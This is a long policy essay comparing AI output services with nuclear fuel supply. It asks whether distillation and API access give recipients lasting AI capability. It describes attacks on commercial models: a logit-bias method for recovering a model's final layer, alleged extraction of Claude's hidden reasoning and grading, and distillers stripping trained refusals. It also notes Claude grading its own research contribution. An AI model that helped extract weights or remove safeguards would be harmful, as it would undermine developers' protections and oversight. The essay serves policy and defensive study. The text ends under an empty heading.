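# Do AI Outputs Give Away Capability in a Way Enriched Uranium Does Not?

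## What a buyer of nuclear fuel receives and what a user of an AI service receives

Nearly all commercial nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, but only a few countries enrich it, and many others buy their fuel abroad. A buyer can run reactors for decades on imported fuel without learning how to build the machines that produced it. Much of the effort to spread nuclear electricity without spreading nuclear weapons depends on this.

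Some AI governance researchers want to borrow this arrangement. A single laboratory would develop the most advanced AI, roughly as a single plant might enrich uranium for a group of countries, and the members would receive its services but not the technology behind them. But an AI service delivers text, code and analysis, which developers also use to train AI models. A country that buys these outputs may therefore gain lasting AI capability by training its own models on them.

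### How uranium becomes fuel

Uranium from the ground is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which are isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights). Reactor fuel depends on uranium-235, which can sustain a fission chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, anything below 20 percent counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and material above 20 percent goes mainly into naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors.

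The usual enrichment method today is the gas centrifuge. A chemical plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when heated. The enrichment plant feeds this gas into a cylinder whose rotor spins at high speed. Uranium-238 is about one percent heavier than uranium-235, so it drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, operators link many centrifuges into a cascade, where each stage enriches it a bit further until the product matches the customer's order. Urenco's *Enrichment Process*, an account by the British-Dutch-German company that runs several such plants, describes how the gas then cools and solidifies inside a transport cylinder. A fuel factory turns it into uranium dioxide powder and presses the powder into pellets. The pellets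 produce heat in the reactor, which the country uses to generate electricity.

A fuel pellet does not help its buyer build a centrifuge rotor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the centrifuges that enrich fuel can also enrich uranium to the levels that weapons need, and a weapons cascade differs from a fuel cascade in how the centrifuges connect. So a state that enriches its own fuel already owns the machines for making bomb material. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, recall that A. Q. Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge know-how in the 1970s and that it ended up in secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. Khan could not have obtained that know-how from deliveries of fuel, however many he received.

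Some schemes therefore aim to supply fuel without spreading enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the work of an expert group appointed by the agency's head, says the main aims of any such scheme are to assure governments that enrichment will not lead to weapons and to assure buyers that the fuel will arrive. The group thought it hard to find an arrangement that satisfies both. EURODIF, a consortium that dates from the 1970s, came fairly close. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for a single plant in France, and each partner's share of the enriched uranium matched its share of the investment. The plant separated the isotopes with porous barriers, an older method than the centrifuge, and only France held the barrier technology.

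The IAEA also keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years. A member state may buy from it when exceptional circumstances cut off every other supply, provided the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no safeguards problem before the agency's board. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million in 2006 to start the reserve. Laura Holgate, presenting the offer, described the intended customers as nations that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel services and so had no enrichment plants. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), a dependable backup builds confidence in nuclear power and makes new enrichment plants unnecessary.

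### How a model becomes a service

An AI service also begins with a large and expensive installation that the customer never sees. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides model training into two phases. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by having it imitate especially good solutions to problems or by rewarding its successful attempts at hard problems.

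Developing a model produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Helen Toner, the interim head of a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that this file is likely several terabytes for a leading model, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Producing it takes a world-class team, months of research, and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the file needs none of that to get the model's full abilities, only enough specialised chips to run it, and can then modify the model or build on it.

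Ordinary customers do not receive the model's weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), which connects their software to a model running on the supplier's computers, and the supplier sends back the model's outputs, such as an explanation, a working program or a translated contract. The supplier can charge for each request, refuse some of them, and close the account. Up to this point the nuclear comparison holds up well, because the supplier keeps the weights and delivers only outputs, much as a nuclear fuel supplier keeps its centrifuges and delivers only fuel.

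The comparison with nuclear fuel begins to weaken with distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation requires no access to the teacher's weights, as CNAS stresses, so protecting the weights does not prevent it. However, Toner told the senators that distillation can only serve as one part of a larger training process and cannot copy an entire model.

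### Benefit, possession and development

Arguments about sharing AI often run together three things that a recipient might gain.

The *benefit* is what the recipient gets by using the product, such as electricity from fuel or an answer from a model. *Independent possession* means having a model that has a given skill and that the supplier cannot switch off. *Development capability* is the ability to train new frontier models, the most capable of their time, without the supplier's help. A *leak* occurs when a product meant to give only the benefit also passes on either of the other two.

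The nuclear trade has rough counterparts for all of these, and there too it is possible to have one without another. A company can own an enrichment plant without knowing how to design its centrifuges. Hibbs and Rengifo describe plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes" in principle, because the companies that run them have no access to the technology inside the machines. A separate firm owns the designs and builds the centrifuges.

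| What the recipient gets | Benefit | Independent possession | Development capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched reactor fuel | Yes | No | No |
| An enrichment plant with sealed centrifuges | Yes | Yes, of a plant | No |
| Answers through an API | Yes | Possibly, by distillation | Perhaps some help |
| A copy of a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Some help |

The row for fuel needs a qualification, because making LEU already takes much of the enrichment effort that weapons-grade uranium requires. The buyer therefore receives the product of that effort, though not the know-how behind it. Most of the dispute is about the row for API answers. A customer could gain independent possession of one skill but not another. For example, a customer might train a student model that matches its teacher at school mathematics but falls far behind it at running a long software project. Whether that counts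 as a serious leak depends on which skills the supplier was trying to keep.

The ability to develop models is even harder to get from outputs. Toner divides what frontier companies guard into the models themselves and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Of these inputs, distillation mainly provides data. Outputs include no chips, and they are at best indirect evidence of the methods that produced the teacher model.

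### Why text behaves unlike fuel

Several plain physical facts lie behind the contrast.

- **Fuel runs out.** A reactor uses up its fuel, and the operator has to come back for more. Each reload gives the supplier a fresh chance to say no. An answer survives its own use. If an AI supplier closes an account, the customer keeps every answer it has saved, along with any model it has already trained on them.
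- **Fuel does not copy.** The IAEA's reserve arrived in 60 cylinders, and selling 20 of them would leave 40. A customer can duplicate a collection of answers at almost no cost and pass it to a third party who never had an account.
- **An inspector can weigh fuel.** Urenco weighs every cylinder, including those that hold the depleted leftovers, to meet the accounting rules of European, American and international authorities. If material goes missing, the books stop balancing. Copying text removes nothing, so there is no shortfall to find. An AI supplier can count the requests it served, but the count does not reveal which answers went into somebody's training set.
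- **Fuel is not a lesson in enrichment.** A centrifuge designer learns nothing useful from a pellet. A model, by contrast, can learn from another model's text directly, because text is what developers train it on.

The last of these differences is easy to overstate, because both products are more useful to a recipient who already has some capability of its own. LEU can be enriched further only if its owner has a cascade, and AI outputs can train a model only if someone supplies chips, engineers and a base model. But AI outputs can improve the recipient's own model, whereas fuel does not improve the recipient's centrifuges.

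The nuclear analogy is stronger for inputs than for outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate, chips in one case and uranium in the other. The same paper acknowledges a significant limit on the output side, since the spread of nuclear weapons offers no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, which, unlike an enrichment plant, can be downloaded.

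*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections to doing so. These are that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a mismatch can be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The question about outputs is a good test of that reply because it is narrower than the standard objections and bears on a specific policy.

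### Where the question arises

That policy is the international laboratory, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and it would distribute the benefits among its member states. They expected its first products to be scientific breakthroughs, and saw it as a strength of the plan that sharing information with one more country costs little or nothing. This is plainly an advantage for a cure or a protein structure, but it also lets the benefits of a frontier model's general outputs be passed on to people whom the members never agreed to supply.

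In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a joint project of the United States and its allies and offers two ways to share the project's model. Users in the member countries could reach it through a central API, or the project could send the weights securely to licensed bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and run their own services. Belfield compares the scheme to a central enrichment plant that ships LEU to power stations under inspection. But an API gives users only answers, while sending the weights puts a working model in another country's hands, and only monitoring or technical locks then keep the licensed body from possessing it independently. The monitoring Belfield describes is meant to stop licensed bodies from copying the model or training dangerous abilities into it, and a customer who only collects answers would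 do neither.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a more recent plan presented as work in progress, makes the tension sharper. It sketches a coalition to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the technology allows it, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. Countries outside the coalition would get cheap but restricted API access and a share of the equity if they agreed to stop training frontier models. In return for promising not to train these models, they would receive outputs that can be used as training material, so the plan depends heavily on how the API access is restricted.

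People disagree about whether AI outputs give away capability in a way that nuclear fuel does not. One empirical question is how much of a model's skill passes to a student model trained on its outputs, for which skills, and at what volume of outputs. Another is what the student's owner can do next, since someone who has caught up with last year's model may still lack the chips, methods and staff to build next year's. Some people also doubt that nuclear fuel was ever as safe to supply as the comparison assumes. AI suppliers can hold things back, for instance by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning or vetting customers, but people disagree about how well such limits work and how much they reduce the service's usefulness to honest customers.

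The remaining disagreement is political. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that AI powers could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. It also distinguishes the reasons for wanting a share. A government that wants economic growth might be content with API access and money, but one that wants technological self-determination is asking for some of the capability that the laboratory would exist to keep in one place.

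## The case that AI outputs give away capability

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells its models' answers but keeps their weights private. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that competitors can distill those answers to gain powerful capabilities far faster and more cheaply than by developing them. CNAS takes the same view. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the case more hesitantly in *AI Distillation Attacks*. All three are writing about Chinese companies that use American models without permission, but the mechanisms they describe would work just as well for a member of an international laboratory with a valid account.

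The best-known way to gain capability from a model's outputs is to train another model on its answers. A customer can also use the model to grade another model in training or to do AI research, extract facts about its internals, or learn from it what is achievable.

### What a teacher's probabilities reveal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities. A customer usually sees only the tokens drawn.

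A model's output probabilities contain much more information than the single output drawn from them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), while looking for a way to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one that needs little enough computation to serve many users. Their models classified images and sounds. They observed that a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. A student model trained to match these small probabilities learns which things the teacher model treats as similar.

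Their method starts from the teacher's logits $v_i$ and computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher value flattens them so that unlikely options count for more. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, so some flattening makes the rest easier to learn from. The student has logits $z_i$ of its own, and the same formula turns them into probabilities $q_i$. Training then reduces the cross-entropy

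$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer also knows the right answers, it can add an ordinary loss $L_{\text{hard}}$ that penalises the student for missing them:

$$L = T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + \lambda L_{\text{hard}}$$

Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly small $\lambda$, so the student learned mostly from the teacher's probabilities. The factor $T^2$ keeps this balance steady when the temperature rises, which would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence. The slope of $L_{\text{soft}}$ with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and a high temperature also shrinks the gap between $q_i$ and $p_i$ by roughly another factor of $T$.

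A single sampled word leaves out information, as an example with a three-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher can continue with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "banana".

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Probability at $T=1$ | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Probability at $T=2$ | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| What one sampled answer shows | chosen | not chosen | not chosen |

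Suppose the student starts with a probability of one third for each word and trains at $T=1$. If it trains only on the sampled word "Canberra", Canberra's logit rises in proportion to 0.67 and the other two fall in proportion to 0.33 each. If it trains on the teacher's probabilities, Canberra's logit rises in proportion to 0.55, while Sydney's falls in proportion to 0.21 and banana's in proportion to 0.33. The student then also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than banana.

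Sampled text also contains this information, but a student learns it more slowly from samples. Averaged over many draws, the training update from sampled words equals the update from the full probabilities. However, "banana" would appear only about once in 460 answers to this prompt, so a student would need hundreds of samples to learn what it could get from one list of probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues also found that a student can learn to recognise one category from a teacher's outputs on others. They trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that had made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it identified 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to various 2s, 5s and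 8s being 3s. A supplier that withheld one topic from its service could in principle leak some skill in it through answers about others, although this student learned from the full probabilities, which customers rarely get.

### Learning from text alone

A developer with nothing but text can still train a student, by raising the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote:

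$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$. Developers use the same formula to train on human-written text. The teacher and student can have quite different designs.

A teacher model has an advantage over the internet as a source of training data because the developer chooses the questions. CNAS stresses that a developer can target particular skills through what it asks and how often. If a student model keeps failing to move databases from one system to another, its developer can request ten thousand worked examples of that task. The supplier's chips generate the examples, which leaves the recipient's own chips free for training.

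Reasoning traces are among the most useful kinds of text for training a student model. For example, there are 85 days between 12 March and 5 June. A student trained only on that answer has one number to imitate and could simply memorise it. A trace would show that 19 days remain in March, April has 30, May has 31, and five days of June follow, for a total of 85. This gives the student a target at each step, and the same steps work for any other pair of dates. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, though Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek got round this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

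Records of agents at work are harder to hide. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. When a customer runs a coding agent on its own computers, those computers execute every command, so the customer can log which files the agent opened, what it tried, which errors came back and what it did next. The supplier can hide the agent's reasoning but not its actions, because the customer is paying for those actions. The customer also learns whether the finished program works, so it can keep only the successful records as training data.

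Imitation has a weakness over long tasks. A student with a 1 percent chance of error at each step will complete a hundred-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and after an error it faces a situation that the teacher's records don't cover. Correcting the student's own attempts deals with this. The student tries the task, the teacher finds the step where the attempt went wrong and continues correctly from there, and the student trains on the continuation. A customer can do this through an ordinary API, since to the supplier it looks like a person asking for help with flawed work.

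### The teacher as grader and task-writer

A student can also improve without copying any of the teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the student writes eight attempts, and the grader supplies only a score for each, 1 for the two that succeed and 0 for the six that fail. The average score is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so training makes each success more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each failure less likely with a weight of 0.25.

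A few lines of code can grade arithmetic, but much valuable work is harder to check. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase into another programming language while preserving every interconnected feature, which takes a highly capable model to judge. A frontier model is therefore most useful as a grader on tasks the recipient can't easily grade another way. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria, and distillers also use frontier models to write the tens of thousands of distinct tasks needed for reinforcement learning.

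Grading matters to this side of the dispute for two reasons. First, judging work is often easier than producing it, so a student could in principle learn to do things that its grader does badly. Second, a mark is very short, so a supplier that hides its model's reasoning or limits the length of its answers still delivers marks. The same goes for data cleaning, where the recipient asks the model to find duplicates and subtle errors in a training set the recipient already owns, then trains on the cleaned set, which contains none of the supplier's text.

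The routes also reinforce one another. If the student in the example had failed all eight times, every attempt would have scored the same, and reinforcement learning would have had no signal to learn from. Imitating a few of the teacher's solutions first might raise the student's success rate to one in eight, which is enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. CNAS describes a similar cycle, in which imitation lets the student solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, and the improved student then writes better material for the next round of pre-training. Once one company has distilled a frontier model's skills into a model that it releases publicly, other companies can distill from that model without sending any requests to the original supplier.

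### Reading parts of a model through its API

Distillation produces a model that behaves like the teacher but has different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer could recover the actual weights of one layer of several commercial models from the models' answers.

Their attack exploited the last step in a language model. The model holds its result as a list of $h$ internal numbers, typically a few thousand, and multiplies the list by a matrix of weights to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so each answer is a list of about 100,000 logits, but it can vary in only $h$ independent ways. If the three-word model above had $h=2$, each set of three logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Two answers would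 normally be enough to determine the plane, and every later answer would be a weighted sum of those two. An attacker can therefore collect answers to random prompts until new ones are weighted sums of old ones. The number of answers needed to reach that point is $h$, the model's width. A little more algebra on the same answers gives the matrix itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

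No supplier returned complete lists of logits, but OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, measured how much each differed from the reference, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. Recovering the full last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model, which had a width of 1,024, and $12 for its babbage model, which had a width of 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not try to recover the full layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

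The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that single layer, because the earlier layers combine their inputs non-linearly. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack impossible or more expensive. One remedy in the paper is to refuse any request that uses both the bias setting and the log-probabilities, a combination the researchers found made their attack ten times cheaper.

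The leak was tiny. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues expected no immediate practical consequences. They left open whether such attacks endanger a developer more than plain distillation does. The episode still gives the case modest support, because two of the largest suppliers had offered both settings for ordinary reasons without realising what the combination gave away. An international laboratory that promised its members it would release only benefits would need to be sure about every such detail of its interface.

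### The service as a research worker

A recipient might be able to use the service for its own AI research without training on the service's outputs. The service could write training code, find out why a training run crashed, or test ideas for a better model. Reactor fuel has no equivalent use, because the electricity it produces can run a centrifuge plant but cannot design a centrifuge.

The best evidence on how much this labour is worth comes from the companies that supply it. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its main figures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to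 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may reflect better choices of task.

The report also puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put it at a little over $600 in mid-August. This increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the October rate, a foreign laboratory with a hundred researchers could buy them the same amount of assistance for $240,000 a day. The laboratory might consider that cheap. In a survey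 of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion, though they measure something else. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) grades the company's research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. None of the work had reached full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind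 of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. The 26 percent should be treated as approximate because the model was grading its own contribution.

Specific tasks show more clearly what a recipient would be buying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. In April 2026, the Claude Mythos Preview model made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, with computing costs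 of $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up the building of better models. In a study The Rundown AI also covers, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

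AI research labour is hard to classify as either benefit or development capability. While the account is open, the recipient is developing models with the supplier's help, which is not yet the ability to do so alone. If the supplier closes the account, the recipient loses the labour but keeps the faster training code, the cleaned data, the results of every experiment and staff who have seen how the work is done. The supplier would also struggle to block this use while keeping the service useful, because finding a bug in a frontier model's training code takes much the same skill as finding one in a hospital's booking system.

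### Learning that something is possible

A powerful model shows rivals that such a model is possible, even if they never gain access to it. Because AI research is uncertain to succeed, this knowledge can change what they invest in. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million on a line of work that would be worth $500 million if it succeeded. If the laboratory puts the chance of success at 10 percent, the expected return is $50 million and it will not invest. If it raises its estimate to 50 percent after seeing a competitor's product, the expected return is $250 million and it will go ahead.

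On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with summaries of the model's reasoning. Other developers could learn from the release, without an account, how far AI mathematics had come. An international laboratory that published only cures and scientific discoveries would reveal similar information.

An API gives a more precise signal of what is possible. A customer can test the model on any task, find out where it is strong, and estimate roughly how much computing an answer takes from its price and speed. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the width of a model for a few dollars, which is a clue to its total size because wider models tend to be larger. Demonstrating that a capability is possible is the route that least distinguishes AI from nuclear technology, which has also had powerful demonstration effects, beginning with the first bombs. Knowing that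 something can be done also falls short of knowing how to do it. This route matters to the argument mainly because it shows that closing the API would not stop the leak entirely.

### Whether the safeguards stay behind

Anthropic and other American companies build protections to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Anthropic also argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep these protections. If so, the recipient gets a more dangerous product than the supplier was willing to sell.

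A student model trained on another model's answers cannot learn some of the supplier's safeguards, because they are not in those answers. The supplier runs separate filters that screen requests and answers, watches accounts for suspicious patterns, and bans offenders.

Refusals are different, because the supplier trains them into the model and they appear as text in its outputs. A student trained on a teacher's refusals along with its other answers would learn to refuse too. The student doesn't learn this habit when the distiller deletes the refusals from the training data or never provokes any, which is likely if it asks only about programming. The distiller's choice of data removes the protection, and a distiller that wanted the refusals could keep them. Developers also train in restrictions of their own. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe replies to questions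 about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects.

If a teacher model reliably refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, its outputs contain little direct instruction in making one, so distillation transfers the least of the knowledge that safeguards protect most tightly. The argument is more convincing for general skills. A student model can learn to navigate an unfamiliar computer system from thousands of harmless programming tasks, and its owner can later use that skill against someone else's network. Anthropic's post includes no measurements of how distilled models respond to dangerous requests, so "unlikely" is a judgement about what distillers will bother to do.

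A weaker claim survives these objections. Once a recipient has a skill independently of the supplier, the recipient decides which safeguards apply to it. That would also be true if the recipient had trained the model unaided, but then the supplier would not have contributed. An international laboratory could no longer enforce a member's promise to keep the safeguards in place by switching anything off, so it would have to rely on the member's good faith or on inspection.

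### What follows for sharing AI like fuel

People who accept this case conclude that a laboratory cannot offer a general AI service to its members and keep the capability to itself. They argue that a service is worth having only if its answers are good enough for serious work, and that answers of that quality can also be used to train another model, grade its attempts, and assist with research. In their view, because members can keep the answers, each year of service gives them more material for building their own models.

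This would undermine the bargain in Forethought's plan, under which countries outside the coalition get API access in exchange for agreeing not to train frontier models. A country that complied for five years and then left would keep its saved answers and improved research tools, whereas a country that leaves a nuclear fuel scheme keeps only its remaining fuel. On this view, the laboratory must share only finished products such as medicines, share a service whose restrictions make it considerably less useful, or accept that its members will catch up to some degree.

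The weakest premise is that the capability passed on through outputs is enough to bring a recipient near the frontier. Showing that a student model learns from a teacher is much easier than showing that a country could use what is learned to build a leading model of its own. IAPS concedes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's existing training and do not always improve it, and that distillation may not help with important methods such as reinforcement learning. Using frontier models as graders partly answers the doubt about reinforcement learning, but a recipient gains little from a teacher's grading where code can check the result. Progress also depends on chips. Anthropic itself says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and OpenAI says that computing power constrains its own research and may become a tighter constraint as agents remove others.

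CNAS is confident that the threat is serious but acknowledges that it lacks a measurement of how much distillation contributes. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Outside analysts also lack the distilled data and the developers' models and training sets. CNAS relies instead on indirect evidence, mainly that skilled, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market invest heavily in collecting the outputs. This suggests that the outputs are worth more to those companies than they cost, which could be true whether the improvement is modest or decisive.

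## The case that outputs do not pass on the means to build frontier AI

Toner told the senators that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models and that this clearly helps them, but she doubts it is the main reason they are so close behind the American leaders. Her subject was intellectual property, but her reasoning supports a wider argument that customers of an AI service can acquire some skills for themselves, mostly those of a model the supplier has since replaced, but very little ability to develop AI. If so, an international laboratory could sell a general service for years without creating a rival.

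### The parts of development that outputs reach

Toner's breakdown of what a frontier company guards shows how much of the work lies outside a model's answers.

| What the company guards | What it consists of | What a customer gets from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights | A student that imitates some of its behaviour |
| Algorithms | Model designs, training recipes, practical know-how, research ideas | Indirect hints |
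| Data | Trillions of words of collected text, expert-written examples, rankings of answers, AI-generated text | New examples, grades and tasks |
| Hardware | Chips and chip designs | Nothing |

Toner says that distilled data can let a developer speed up or skip certain phases of its own work, and might recreate part of a competitor's training set. But such data make up a small share of the text a model needs. A customer who collected five million answers of 2,000 tokens each would have 10 billion tokens, less than one percent of the multi-trillion-word collections that frontier developers train on. A model may, however, learn more from each of these tokens than from one taken from a random web page.

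Algorithmic secrets are often only a few sentences long, and Toner says researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one company to another when they change jobs. A developer can leave its training notes out of the training data, and then no prompt will extract them from the model.

None of the thefts Toner lists were carried out through a model. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026, copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American developers. Three known thefts cannot establish that outputs reveal little, but they suggest that people who want the means to build a model look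 for them inside developers and their suppliers. An international laboratory that secured its API but neglected its staff and computers would be protecting the less valuable target.

### Distilling a model and stealing one

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj (2026) objects to calling distillation theft. A distiller sees only what the model returns, whereas a thief breaks into the developer's systems and downloads the weights or source code.

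He finds that American intellectual property law fits distillation badly. Copyright can protect a developer's code, which a distiller never sees, but it does not cover AI-written text that lacks enough human authorship. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

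The developers' best legal argument is that collecting answers through thousands of coordinated accounts reveals more than any ordinary customer could learn. A US appeals court once let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj replies that that case also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. He thinks the legal answer would change if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning or its token probabilities, which would also teach a student model the most. In his view, distillers most clearly break the law when they use false identities or other unlawful means to get around a supplier's safeguards.

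The legal distinction settles who has done something wrong, but not how much skill has passed. A student model could match its teacher on every test even if its owner never broke into a computer. The distinction would also do little to protect an international laboratory. A member country with a valid account commits no fraud by saving the answers, so the laboratory would depend on whatever its own agreement prohibited.

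In practice, however, someone who steals a model's weights gets all the skills in them, including ones they never thought to look for, while a distiller gets an approximation of the skills it asked about.

### What the student's owner must already have

A distiller normally starts with a base model, one that has finished pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He was proposing a way to measure progress, not discussing distillation. But if he is right, a teacher model's answers can draw out and direct what a base model has already learned far more easily than they can make up for a weak base model.

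The recipient need not do this pre-training itself, which weakens the argument considerably. A country can download a model whose developer has published the weights and train it further. According to *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But under an international monopoly, only the laboratory could train frontier models, so nobody else would publish new ones and recipients would have to build on aging base models.

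The recipient also needs engineers who can choose the questions, discard bad answers and run the training. Toner warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative. This implies that outputs help most when the recipient already has a strong team. A small member state without one might save every answer it received and still be unable to do much with them. However, the service could do some of the missing engineers' work while the state's account remained open.

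Distillers also have to choose which skills to copy. Anthropic says the three Chinese companies it caught concentrated on the skills that most set Claude apart: coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. People who doubt the threat can call the result a partial copy. But coding is the skill AI research needs most, so this partial copy could bring its owner closer to being able to build frontier AI than a broader copy that was weak at programming.

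### Returning to the teacher

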